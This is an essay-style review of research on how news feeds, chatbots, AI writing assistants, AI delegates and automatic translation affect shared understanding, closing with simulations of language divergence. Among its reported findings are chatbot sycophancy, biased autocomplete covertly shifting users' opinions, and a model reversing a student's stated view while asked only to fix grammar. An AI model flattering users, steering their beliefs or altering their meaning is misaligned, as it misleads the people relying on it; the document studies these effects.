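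Later experiments weaken the conclusion that feed algorithms have no political effect. Gauthier and colleagues assigned 4,965 active users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched from chronological to ranked moved towards conservative positions by about 0.12 standard deviations, but people who switched the other way did not move back. Those who switched to the ranked feed had started following conservative activists, and people generally kept following such accounts after ranking was turned off, which may explain the difference. If so, the Meta experiments came too late to detect this effect, because years of ranking had already shaped whom their participants followed. However, the X experiment covers one platform at one time, and people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in unmeasured ways. Neither switch had a significant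 effect on affective polarization, which is hostility between supporters of different parties.

Other ways of ranking can reduce that hostility a little. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues recruited 9,386 people who installed a browser extension that changed their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 election. Some of the five new algorithms promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics. Across all five, the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one fell by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. The gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the drop equals roughly two and a half years of growth. The extension did not work on phones, which may have kept the effect small. By contrast, *Rewarding Engagement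 and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found in a controlled experiment that personalising a ranking and rewarding engagement together made audiences more polarised.

People can detest each other's politics and still agree on what happened yesterday, so hostility is only an indirect measure of whether they can understand one another. Political knowledge is a closer measure. It did not change in the experiment by Guess and colleagues, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on news knowledge across their five algorithms. These results are the sceptics' best evidence because they suggest that people learn about the main events whatever their feed shows them, perhaps from television, co-workers or family. But each experiment changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone around them with their usual feeds. If everyone's feed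 changed at once, those co-workers and relatives might know less too.

### Chatbots as a source of news

The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its Digital News Report. For the first time, social media and video networks were the most common source of news, used by 54 per cent of people, compared with 52 per cent for television and 51 per cent for news organisations' own websites and apps (The Online Citizen, *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low*, 2026). The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that only 10 per cent of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, and only 1 per cent called them their main source. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that use was not rising in Britain or the United States.

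Most people who get news from chatbots also get it elsewhere. While 54 per cent of people get news from social and video networks, including chatbots raises the share to only 56 per cent, so at least four in five chatbot news users must also get news from those networks. Using chatbots for news is more common among the most intensive news consumers (18 per cent) than among those who get news once a day (7 per cent), and more common in the youngest group (17 per cent) than in the oldest (5 per cent).

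These users mostly ask about news they have already come across. The most common use was asking follow-up questions (42 per cent), ahead of getting the latest news (35 per cent) and summarising (34 per cent). A third used chatbots to judge whether a source was reliable. Someone who reads an article and then asks ChatGPT about it has still read the same article as its other readers.

A chatbot user may also go back to the source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that only 4 per cent of people regularly click through. The Reuters Institute calculated that percentage from everyone surveyed in 27 markets, but only 9 per cent of them used chatbots for news, so about four in ten of those users say they click through often or always. People tend to overstate such habits in surveys, so the true figure is probably lower.

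The answers have often been poor. In the EBU and BBC study, journalists evaluated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent, most often with sources, and significant accuracy problems in 20 per cent. These answers, from May and June 2025, are now old, and the systems were already improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent since an earlier round.

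Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same month, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found several models repeating false claims about fake images and wars, even after it published corrections.

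Errors of this kind do not necessarily fragment public deliberation. If a chatbot gives everyone the same wrong death toll for an earthquake, they all share the same false belief, and one correction can reach them all. Common ground suffers more when different people get different answers to the same question.

### Whether the answer depends on who asks

The EBU and BBC report gives an example labelled "Different 'facts' for different users". ChatGPT, asked in French for Canada's Radio-Canada whether Trump was starting a trade war, answered that he was, mainly against Canada and Mexico. Perplexity, asked the same question in Dutch for VRT, also answered yes, but mainly against the European Union.

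But these answers came from two different assistants, and each question included an instruction to use that broadcaster's own reporting where possible. A Canadian and a Belgian newspaper might well have differed in the same way. Both readers would also have learned of the same trade war, even though they disagreed about its main target.

Language seems to affect the quality of answers. Between 26 and 67 per cent of answers had significant problems, depending on the participating broadcaster, although each had only about 120 answers and some graders may have been stricter than others. Answers to English questions were more likely to include links to sources. Georgia's public broadcaster found that assistants usually relied on English-language summaries even when it told them to use Georgian reporting. A Georgian who relies on an assistant may therefore have more in common with an American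 reader and less with a neighbour who watches Georgian television.

The same chatbot can also give the same person different answers on different days. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers put 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some were inconsistent over time, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. Several models also gave the same answer for the whole UK when the correct answer differed between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

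Much less is known about the effects of stated identity and remembered history, which matter most for the fragmentation argument. A chatbot that knows a user's politics could flatter that user. A companion guide to the EBU and BBC study lists sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, among the known faults of news assistants. This shows that the problem occurs, but not how often two people with different politics get different facts.

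The propaganda test offers a little reassurance. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how NPR and NewsGuard gave six chatbots 30 questions built around false claims. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled. All six chatbots caught the mistake. A user who believed the Russian version would probably have phrased the question that way, and would have been corrected. Still, one loaded question is a much weaker signal of a user's views than a year of remembered conversations.

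A better test would use one assistant and many accounts that differ only in their stated politics or stored history. Researchers would ask each account the same questions about recent events several times and compare the facts in the answers. They would also need identical accounts as a baseline. Without the matched accounts in the TikTok audit, anyone comparing two locations would have blamed location for differences that appeared anyway. No large study of this kind seems to exist for news questions.

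### Is generated content different in kind?

A sceptic can point out that people made the same predictions about feeds, whose effects turned out to be modest. The usual reply is that the feed experiments reordered or added existing posts. None tested content made for a single reader.

Ranking can only show people an agreeable article that somebody has already written, whereas a language model can write one on request, as it did for Bergstrom and Ogbunu's football fan. Ranked posts are also visible to other people. When a Japanese account shared the fabricated picture of a robbed French couple, tens of thousands of people saw it, and any of them could dispute it in public. A false claim in a language model's private answer may have only one reader, so nobody else can notice it.

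The co-exposure figures support this reply less than one might expect. Two identical TikTok accounts already share only about one video in five, so generated content would remove only a small overlap. Generated answers about a public event would also still concern the same event, and they may closely resemble one another because so many people use the same few models. For news, losing a public record that others can check therefore seems a bigger danger than losing shared items. The number of shared items matters more for private entertainment, where people have no outside event in common.

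How much people see in common also depends on whether they encounter news alone. Kwong (2026), in *Newsroom AI agents should help people talk about the news*, criticizes publishers for designing news products for solitary users, although people have long made sense of the news at the dinner table or in group chats. He describes Canada's Farm Radio Forum, which ran from 1941 to 1965. Each week about 1,600 discussion groups received the same guide to go with a national broadcast, and the following week's programme included some of their responses. Kwong expects personal AI assistants to join group chats soon, first to book holidays and dinners and later also to answer questions about the news. An assistant that replies in the chat gives everyone the same answer, and anyone who thinks it is wrong can object in front of the others. If five friends each ask their own assistant instead, they may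 get five different answers and never compare them.

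## Speaking for people: suggested words, rewritten messages and AI delegates

People increasingly let AI systems choose some of their words when they discuss what they have seen. A system may suggest a ready-made reply, finish a sentence, write a whole message from a few notes, or hold the conversation in the person's place. As the system writes more, the sender decides less about the message, and the recipient can infer less about the sender.

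*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that by late 2024 people were using AI to help write about 18 per cent of consumers' complaints about financial services, up to 24 per cent of corporate press releases, nearly 14 per cent of United Nations press releases and just under 10 per cent of small firms' job advertisements. Growth seemed to have levelled off, perhaps because text from newer models is harder to recognise. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent analysis of a large machine-learning conference's 75,000 reviews for 2026. Detection software attributed 21 per cent of them to language models, although the conference forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI.

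Private messages are harder to count because outsiders can't sample them. Suggested replies made up 12 per cent of messages sent through Gmail in 2017, as Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues note in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023). There seems to be no comparable public figure for 2026.

### Tapping a suggested reply

Hohenstein and colleagues found that suggested replies change a conversation even though the sender chooses whether to use them. They had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue in a chat app, and randomly decided, separately for each person, whether Google's suggested replies appeared. Nobody could see whether their partner had them. Suggestions made up 14.3 per cent of messages, and people who had them sent messages about 10 per cent faster.

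People rated partners who used more suggestions as more cooperative and felt closer to them. But they gave lower ratings to partners they suspected of using suggestions, whether or not the suspicion was correct. These suspicions were mostly guesswork, as actual use explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in them (a correlation of 0.22). Random assignment makes the first result fairly solid. The second is only a correlation, and people may have been quicker to suspect partners they already disliked.

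In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, some people got only negative suggestions and others only positive ones. Conversations with the negative suggestions were more negative, although the messages people typed themselves hardly differed. Google's suggestions affected the tone much as the positive ones did. Someone who receives "Sounds great!" therefore can't tell whether the sender was pleased or just tapped a suggested reply. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and relationships, concludes that recipients object less to the AI than to the idea that the sender left the effort to it.

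### Writing alongside an assistant

Autocomplete lets writers edit every word, but its suggestions arrive while they are still working out what they think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that favoured one answer. People with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write in agreement with it, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

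In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined how an AI assistant's suggestions influence what people write. They analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions on the same question, and showed 19 people a replay of their own session and asked what they had been thinking. A suggestion typically appeared when the writer paused for about two seconds. Many writers had not finished forming their own ideas by then, so they judged whether they agreed with the suggestion and built on it if they did. Essays were more likely to cover a topic if the assistant had suggested it, even after accounting for text that writers had accepted outright. The writers still felt fully in control, because they could have changed anything.

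Assistants can also change what people believe. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant that suggested phrases in favour of the tests, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before they began. On a five-point scale, those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the shift did not come only from learning new arguments.

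In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of an essay that begins "In my view", which the assistant completes with a claim that the death penalty violates the American constitution. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, while those of the control group did not change. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the team, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

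In the first experiment, about 30 per cent of the people with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions, yet their opinions were still closer to its position than the control group's were. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because people who refuse every suggestion may already have differed from the control group. The researchers also deliberately biased the assistant and measured opinions soon after the task, so an ordinary assistant may shift opinions less, and the shift may fade.

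The effect on public debate depends on who shares an assistant. If supporters of two parties use assistants with opposite slants, a shift of half a point each way moves them a full point farther apart. If everyone uses the same assistant, they all move in the same direction. Naaman worries about the second case, because a single biased model with many users could decide a close election.

### Letting a model write the message

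Many people now give a model some notes or a draft and approve what comes back. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured how this changes readers' impressions of the writer. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political proposals. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used only the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph to write a new paragraph, which the participant could edit. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing where they came from.

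With AI help, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic, but 3.7 points less angry. Readers also took them to be better educated, richer and much more likely to be native English speakers. The effect was largest for people whose own writing made a weak impression. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, compared with fewer than 3 for those who had already seemed confident.

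The change was smaller when the writer supplied more. Averaged over 20 scales, it was 10.5 points when the model was given only the rating, 10.2 with bullet points, 6.0 when it was asked to improve a full paragraph and 4.8 when it was asked for a rewrite. Writers could have corrected these changes, but they edited only 23 per cent of the AI paragraphs, and they preferred the AI version to their own in 63 per cent of cases.

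Röttger and colleagues call the changes distortions, which may be too strong in some cases because the writer's own paragraph is also an imperfect record of her opinion. Someone who writes haltingly may hold a firm view, and about half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better. However, the AI also made writers look more extreme, and most said they did not want that.

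The changes affect how readers treat the writer. In a further study, readers received 20 pence and decided how much to entrust to a paragraph's author, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers entrusted about 1.6 pence more to authors who had AI help. Paragraphs written with AI help were also slightly more persuasive, and both effects were strongest where the AI had changed readers' impressions the most. Readers were relying on signs of confidence and competence that came partly from the model.

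Röttger and colleagues had little success with simple remedies. Warning writers changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred, and a 113-word instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's stance had no significant effect. In a more elaborate method, the model wrote several versions, and software trained on readers' ratings picked the one likely to seem closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI version in only 49 per cent of cases, down from 59, because the chosen versions also seemed less clear and confident. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to adopt the method. Instructions may work better for code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) reports that telling models to preserve the original reduces unnecessary changes to programs.

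Abdulhai and colleagues found an apparently opposite effect on opinions. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Among people who let a model write much of the essay, the share of neutral essays was 69 per cent higher than among people who had no model. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without it. The two studies probably differ because the model in the British study always had some indication of the writer's position and argued for it, whereas a model given only an essay question tends to weigh both sides. The heavy users had also chosen to rely on the model, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with.

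Even a request for light corrections can change what a writer says. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three small commercial models 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, with instructions ranging from expanding the essay to fixing only its grammar. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked to fix only the grammar, reversed the comparison by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and it removed the "perhaps". It is less clear how often such reversals happen, because the study's main measure turns each essay into a list of numbers and compares the lists, and a change of style can show up as a change of meaning.

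### Messages that pass through several models

Suppose Anna gives her assistant three points, it turns them into a page, and Ben's assistant reduces the page to two sentences. Anna can check the page, but she never sees the two sentences. Unless Ben opens the page, he can't tell whether Anna left something out or his own assistant did.

Errors can build up as a text passes from model to model. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one news item, translated through Thai, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After two rounds, the load had become a single stone slab. After ten, the lorry had become a bus, and after a hundred, the text described a small car receiving compensation for a collision with a rock and an explosion.

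Translation through French, German and Dutch preserved the facts much better than translation through Thai or Chinese. In the hardest test, each round took the text through four languages and back to English. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, only about 5 per cent of the claims in the text still matched the original. Models also lost facts when they repeatedly reworded an English text, even though they were instructed to keep its full meaning.

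Mohamed and colleagues found that a stricter prompt reduced the loss, as did lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. In translations through French with the temperature close to zero, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady.

These models were small, and few messages go through 100 rounds. The most likely exceptions are posts that many people's assistants rewrite and pass on. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) finds that biases too slight to matter in a single output can add up over repeated rewrites and pull texts towards a typical tone, difficulty and length.

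Larger models lose less at each step. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. They used pairs of instructions that should restore the original document, such as splitting an accounting ledger by type of expense and then merging it again. The three best models, all leading systems in spring 2026, preserved 94 to 97 per cent of the content after two edits and 72 to 81 per cent after twenty. Letting models use tools to edit the files did not help. The errors were few but serious, and nothing in the document flagged them.

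Newer models probably do better, and a message is easier to handle than a ledger. Anna and Ben's exchange involves only two steps, so the figures after two edits are more relevant. Based on those figures, most messages would probably arrive largely intact. Rare serious errors are the bigger problem, because neither Anna nor Ben reads both the page and the summary.

### Delegates that speak alone

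An AI delegate takes part in a discussion or negotiation in a person's place. The person can instruct it beforehand and read the record afterwards, but does not approve each message.

One part of the study by Röttger and colleagues comes close to using an AI delegate. The model was given only a person's rating of a proposal, such as 80 out of 100 for agreement, and had to make up every reason. Writers still preferred its paragraph to their own more than half the time. But they could read the paragraph before choosing it, which someone with a delegate may never do.

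Someone who argues with Anna's delegate can infer roughly which side she is on, but not whether she holds the reasons it gives or has ever thought of them. This is a problem for deliberation because if Ben refutes a reason that the delegate made up, Anna has no cause to change her mind. Her opinion never rested on that reason. Two delegates can also confirm to each other that they have understood, in the way Clark and Brennan describe, without Anna or Ben understanding anything.

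Lawyers, diplomats and union negotiators also speak for absent people, and public life depends on them. But they can consult those people, they face consequences if they ignore their instructions, and the other side knows whom they represent. An AI delegate could also stop and ask when its instructions don't cover something, but each question would take up some of the time the user sent the delegate to save.

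In practice, approving messages may not differ much from delegating them. Writers in Röttger's study left 77 per cent of the AI paragraphs unedited. When participants in the chat-room experiment by Huq and colleagues adopted a suggestion, they sent it unchanged 96 per cent of the time.

### How suggestions change who talks to whom

Huq and colleagues studied whether suggestions affect whom people choose to talk to. They published their plan in advance and ran 80 sessions, each with 6 to 15 Americans. Participants first gave their opinions on seven controversial topics, and each group then discussed the topic on which its members' opinions were most evenly spread. People started in rooms of three or four. The discussion had four three-minute rounds, and after each round people could stay, move to another room or open a new one.

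In 20 of the sessions people had no help. In another 20 they had individual assistance, in which GPT-4o was given only the user's own stance and told to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". On immigration, for example, it suggested a message that dismissed "fear-driven narratives". In a further 20 they had relational assistance, in which GPT-4o was also given the stances of the others in the room and told to acknowledge their points and look for common ground while staying true to the user's view. One of its suggestions combined concern for children's safety with the idea that migrants can enrich a community.

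The main measure was stance assortativity, the correlation between the opinions of people who share a room. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean more segregation. Suppose three people at each end of the opinion scale are divided into two rooms of three. If each camp has its own room, assortativity is 1. If one person from each camp then swaps places, each room contains one pair who agree and two pairs who disagree, and assortativity falls to (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33.

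With relational assistance, assortativity fell by an average of 0.135 over the four rounds, while without assistance it stayed level or rose slightly. The swap in the example lowers it by 1.33, about ten times as much, so the average effect is modest. It is about the average change across 20 such six-person sessions if the swap happened in two and nothing changed in the rest.

Individual assistance barely changed assortativity, but it pushed the rooms further apart. The average distance between the opinions in different rooms grew by about 0.11 points a round without assistance, and individual assistance added a further 0.18 points a round. Both results can hold because assortativity compares people within a room, whereas the distance compares one room with another.

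Persuasion can't explain much of this, since only 6.4 per cent of participants changed their stance at any point. About a third left their room after each round, with no significant difference between the conditions, so relational assistance must have affected where people went rather than whether they left.

Huq and colleagues think tone was the reason. Relational suggestions made the conversations more positive, and people offered them also wrote more positively when they typed their own messages. Without assistance, people wrote less positively the more the others in their room disagreed with them, and relational assistance nearly removed this tendency. Rooms that exchanged many positive messages tended to become more mixed in the next round. These effects appeared even though a quarter of the people with relational assistance never used a suggestion. The heaviest users also sent the most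 messages, so AI still wrote 37 per cent of the total.

The explanation is less certain than the effect. The researchers randomized which assistance each session got, but not how positive each session became, and two steps in the explanation only just reached statistical significance.

Huq and colleagues also tried simply asking people to be more conciliatory. In 20 further sessions, a permanent message on the screen asked people to acknowledge others' points, find common ground and use a cooperative tone. Messages became a little more positive, by about a quarter as much as with relational assistance, but segregation did not change. A gracious reply to an opponent is probably hard to write within three minutes while others are typing, even for someone who wants to. These sessions took place in May 2026, about ten months after the others, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

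The discussion lasted twelve minutes, among anonymous strangers who could leave a room freely, which is harder to do in a family or a workplace. The effect might grow over months, or it might vanish once users learned to recognise the conciliatory tone as the assistant's, given how Hohenstein's participants rated partners they suspected of using suggestions. Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to be divisive, so individual assistance may do less harm in everyday life than it did here. Huq and colleagues measured who shared a room and how positively they wrote, but not whether people in the mixed rooms understood one another any better.

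## What network models say about when communities separate

A twelve-minute chat can show who people choose to talk to, but separate languages take years to develop, which is too long for an experiment on a whole society. Physicists and computer scientists have instead built simulations in which simple artificial speakers, called agents, talk to one another under fixed rules. These simulations show how much contact between groups is needed for all the agents to end up with one language.

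The agents in these models are much simpler than people. Baronchelli (2017) argues in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* that this matters less than one might think, because people in large numbers behave in surprisingly regular ways. Researchers can also hope to understand a simple model fully, whereas a more realistic one may give results that are hard to interpret.

### Agreeing on a word

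In the naming game, a population has to agree on a word for one object. Each agent keeps a list of words for it, which is empty at the start. At each step, the simulation picks two connected agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer. They follow three rules:

1. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
2. If the hearer's list contains the word, the exchange succeeds, and both agents delete all their other words.
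3. If the hearer's list doesn't contain the word, the exchange fails, and the hearer adds it.

When any agent can talk to any other, almost every exchange fails at first, and the agents invent about one word for every two agents. The words spread until the agents' lists overlap and exchanges start to succeed. One word then takes over quite abruptly, without any agent planning it. Baronchelli reports that the number of exchanges needed to agree on a word grows roughly as N to the power 1.5, where N is the number of agents, so doubling the population multiplies the number of exchanges by about 2.8.

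Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues, in *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks*, ran the game on many kinds of network, and the population reached agreement on almost all of them. The notable exception was a population of 100 groups in which everyone could talk to everyone else in their own group, but only single links joined one group to another. Each group soon agreed on its own word, and the population then kept 100 words for a long time. Chance can eventually break such a stalemate, but this takes longer in larger populations.

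Words do not spread easily from one group to another, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that Anna's group says "couch", Ben's says "sofa", and they are the only link between the groups. When Anna says "couch" to Ben, he adds it to his list. His next exchange will probably be with a friend from his group who knows only "sofa". If Ben listens, he hears "sofa" and deletes "couch". If he speaks, he says "sofa" half the time, with the same result, and "couch" half the time, in which case his friend learns it. If he is equally likely to speak or listen, he loses the new word three times out of four. Even when he keeps it, only two people in his group know it.

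More links between groups make separation harder to sustain. Palombi and Toti (2018), in *Topological aspects of the multi-language phases of the Naming Game*, found that groups in very large populations can keep separate words indefinitely if the links between them are no more than about 10 to 20 per cent of the links within them. For two groups of equal size, this limit is about 9 to 17 per cent of each agent's links.

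The proportion of links between communities matters more than the number of communities. In *Local communities obstruct global consensus*, Lou, Chen and colleagues (2018) simulated 1,000 agents in communities of different sizes. In one set of runs, a population that began with 100 communities of five always agreed on a single word. A population that began with ten communities of 50, which had relatively fewer links to one another, still had 9.7 words on average after ten million exchanges. When the links between communities were dense enough, neither the number nor the size of the communities made a difference.

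### Cutting ties

Agents in the naming game keep talking to partners they don't understand, whereas people often give up and talk to someone else. Raducha and Gubiec model this switching in *Predicting language diversity with complex networks* (2018), building on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1997 model of how culture spreads.

Each agent's language has F traits, such as groups of words or grammar rules, and each trait has one of q possible values. At each step, the simulation picks an agent and one of its neighbours and counts the traits they share, m. What happens next depends on m:

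- If they share every trait, nothing changes.
- If they share some, then with probability m/F the agent copies one of the neighbour's other traits.
- If they share none, the agent cuts the tie and forms a new one with a neighbour of one of its neighbours.

Agents who are already similar therefore become more similar. If each agent has three traits, a pair that shares one moves closer in a third of its encounters, and a pair that shares two does so in two-thirds.

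The outcome depends on q, which sets how varied the languages are at the start. When q is small, almost all agents end up sharing one language in a connected network. When q is larger, the network breaks into many small pieces, each with its own language. At still higher values, some of the pieces rejoin, and agents with different languages remain linked.

If each agent has F traits and each trait has q possible values, the chance that two random agents share no values at the start is (1 − 1/q)^F. With three traits, that chance is 12.5 per cent if each trait has two possible values, 51 per cent if each has five and 94 per cent if each has fifty. With fifty values, nearly every first encounter removes the link between the two agents.

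In Raducha and Gubiec's model, larger populations end up with more languages, which agrees with counts for the Solomon Islands and, less clearly, for countries. Axelrod's original version predicted the opposite. The agreement is only weak support for the new model, because many other models could produce the same trend, and Raducha and Gubiec note that the number of languages in a country also depends on its laws, wars and colonial history.

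### Learning from several teachers

Children learn a language by hearing a limited sample of sentences and working out the rest, rather than by negotiating one word at a time. *Spatial community structure impedes language amalgamation in a population-based iterated learning model* (Sains, Houghton and Bullock, 2023) simulates this process with iterated learning, in which each generation learns from the one before and then teaches the next.

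A language in this model links 256 meanings to 256 signals, each a string of eight bits (zeros and ones). Every agent has a small neural network that learns to interpret signals. In each generation, randomly chosen adults teach samples of their language to the agents they can reach. The simulation continually removes adults and adds new agents, which know nothing at first and become adults after five generations. Because learners hear only some of the 256 pairs, languages with a simple structure survive best. Typically, each bit of the meaning ends up setting one bit of the signal.

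Sains and colleagues created six communities of five agents. A teacher always reaches the other four members of its own community and reaches each of the 25 outsiders with probability p. On average it reaches 4 insiders and 25p outsiders, so the between-community contact rate is 25p/(4 + 25p).

The simulations ran for 1,000 generations at different contact rates. All six communities reliably came to share one language when the rate was above about 18 per cent, which corresponds to a p of only 0.035. At that level, a teacher reaches fewer than one outsider per generation on average. With slightly less contact, a community could fail to agree fully even among its own members. In one run at 15 per cent, a community received enough outside influence to disturb its own language but not enough to adopt another.

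Sains and colleagues then arranged the communities in a ring, so that contact became rarer with distance. Neighbouring communities had contact with probability p, those two steps apart with p² and those on opposite sides with p³. In this arrangement, a shared language formed reliably only once the contact rate reached about 30 per cent. Neighbours agreed easily, but different sets of neighbours agreed on different languages, and these larger blocs resisted merging. At the 30 per cent threshold p is about 0.15, so a teacher reaches a given agent on the opposite side of the ring only about once in 300 attempts. The average contact rate can therefore be high even when the groups furthest apart have almost no contact.

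In one ring with 15 per cent contact, the six communities ended up with four languages. All four used the same signals with different meanings, so this model, unlike the naming game, can represent semantic divergence. Some pairs of these languages treated three of the eight bits the same way, but such a pair can agree on at most 32 of the 256 meanings, because a single different bit makes a different signal.

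### Adding a translator

None of these three models includes a translator. The calculations below add one as an illustration and are not results from the simulations.

Suppose that software translates between Anna and Ben in the naming game. She says "couch" and he hears "sofa", which is on his list, so the exchange succeeds. Anna keeps "couch" because it worked. Ben learns nothing new, and if he had picked up "couch" earlier, he now deletes it. If software translates every exchange between the groups, no word passes from one group to the other, and the stalemate that chance might have ended becomes permanent. Researchers often track the game by its success rate, and because every exchange between the groups now succeeds, they would appear by that measure to have agreed on a word.

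Suppose p is 0.10 in the version of the learning model without the ring. Contact between communities then makes up 2.5/6.5, or 38 per cent, of all teaching, about twice the threshold. Now suppose translation strips the foreign forms from 80 per cent of the messages between communities, so learners pick up another community's usage only from the remaining 20 per cent. The effective p falls to 0.02, and the effective contact rate to 0.5/4.5, or 11 per cent. In the simulations, communities at that level were partway towards a shared language but did not reach it reliably.

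This calculation leaves out the translated messages, which learners hear in their own community's forms and which therefore reinforce local usage. Including them lowers the share of foreign forms in what learners hear to 0.5/6.5, or 8 per cent.

The 80 per cent figure is invented, and the result depends on it. If p starts at 0.10, the effective rate falls below 18 per cent only once translation strips about 65 per cent of cross-community messages. Translation can also create contact. With 80 per cent stripped, p would have to rise from 0.10 to about 0.18, an increase of about 76 per cent, to bring the communities back to the threshold. An increase of about a fifth, like the rise in trade that followed translation on eBay, would not be enough, but automatic translation on a social network may increase contact far more.

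The calculation also assumes that, without the software, people would have communicated directly. French and Japanese users of X who could never have read each other's posts lose no direct contact when X translates them. The people who lose it are those who would otherwise have had it, such as colleagues who would have spoken English together, or two political camps that share a language but let their AI assistants reword every message.

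Translation has a more hopeful effect in the model with rewiring, because two agents who share no traits no longer need to cut their tie. The tie may become useful later if one of them picks up one of the other's traits from a third agent. But if translation also removes the need to copy traits, the network stays connected while its languages remain separate.

### When every translator has the same style

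These calculations assume that the translator adapts each message to its reader. If all translators instead write in one common style, they act as a broadcaster that every group hears. The following table shows, in rounded percentages, what learners hear in the learning model when p is 0.10 and 80 per cent of cross-community messages are translated.

| | Own community's forms | Other communities' forms | Common machine style |
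|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| Translator adapts to each reader | 92 | 8 | 0 |
| All translators share one style | 62 | 8 | 31 |

In the last row, learners hear even less of one another's language than those at the 18 per cent threshold, but all six communities get almost a third of their input from the same source. The communities could well end up sharing a language that none of them started with.

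The naming game shows how this might happen. Suppose every translated message says "settee". The first time Ben hears the word, he adds it to his list. An exchange in his group may then make him delete it, but if he hears it again before that happens, he deletes "sofa" instead. Members of Anna's group delete "couch" in the same way, so both groups move towards "settee" even if Anna and Ben never hear each other's own words.

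A broadcaster of this kind resembles what researchers call a committed minority, a set of agents who always use the same word. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) summarises estimates of how large such a minority must be to overturn an established word. The estimate is 25 per cent from an experiment with human groups and between 10 and 40 per cent from theoretical models. The 31 per cent in the table is above the human figure, but software that rewrites everyone's messages is not quite the same as a group of people who refuse to change their word.

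Position in the network also matters, and an assistant that talks to millions of people is about as well connected as possible. Dall'Asta and colleagues compared two versions of the naming game on a network of 10,000 agents, some of whom had far more links than others. Agreement came much faster when the well-connected agents mostly spoke than when they mostly listened. On the most uneven network that Passaro and colleagues tested, a committed minority of 3 per cent was typically enough if its members had the most links, compared with 16 per cent if they were placed at random and 35 per cent if they had the fewest links.

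The same amount of translation can preserve differences if the software imitates the reader, or erase them if it writes in its own style. Real assistants probably do some of both.

### Populations of language models

Language models can play these games too. The results are most relevant to AI delegates that talk to one another. Large groups of agents already do this. Passaro and colleagues mention about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026.

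Language models usually agree, and they do so quickly. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that the models that reached agreement in the naming game were 2 to 28 times faster than the classical agents, which needed a median of 2,076 exchanges.

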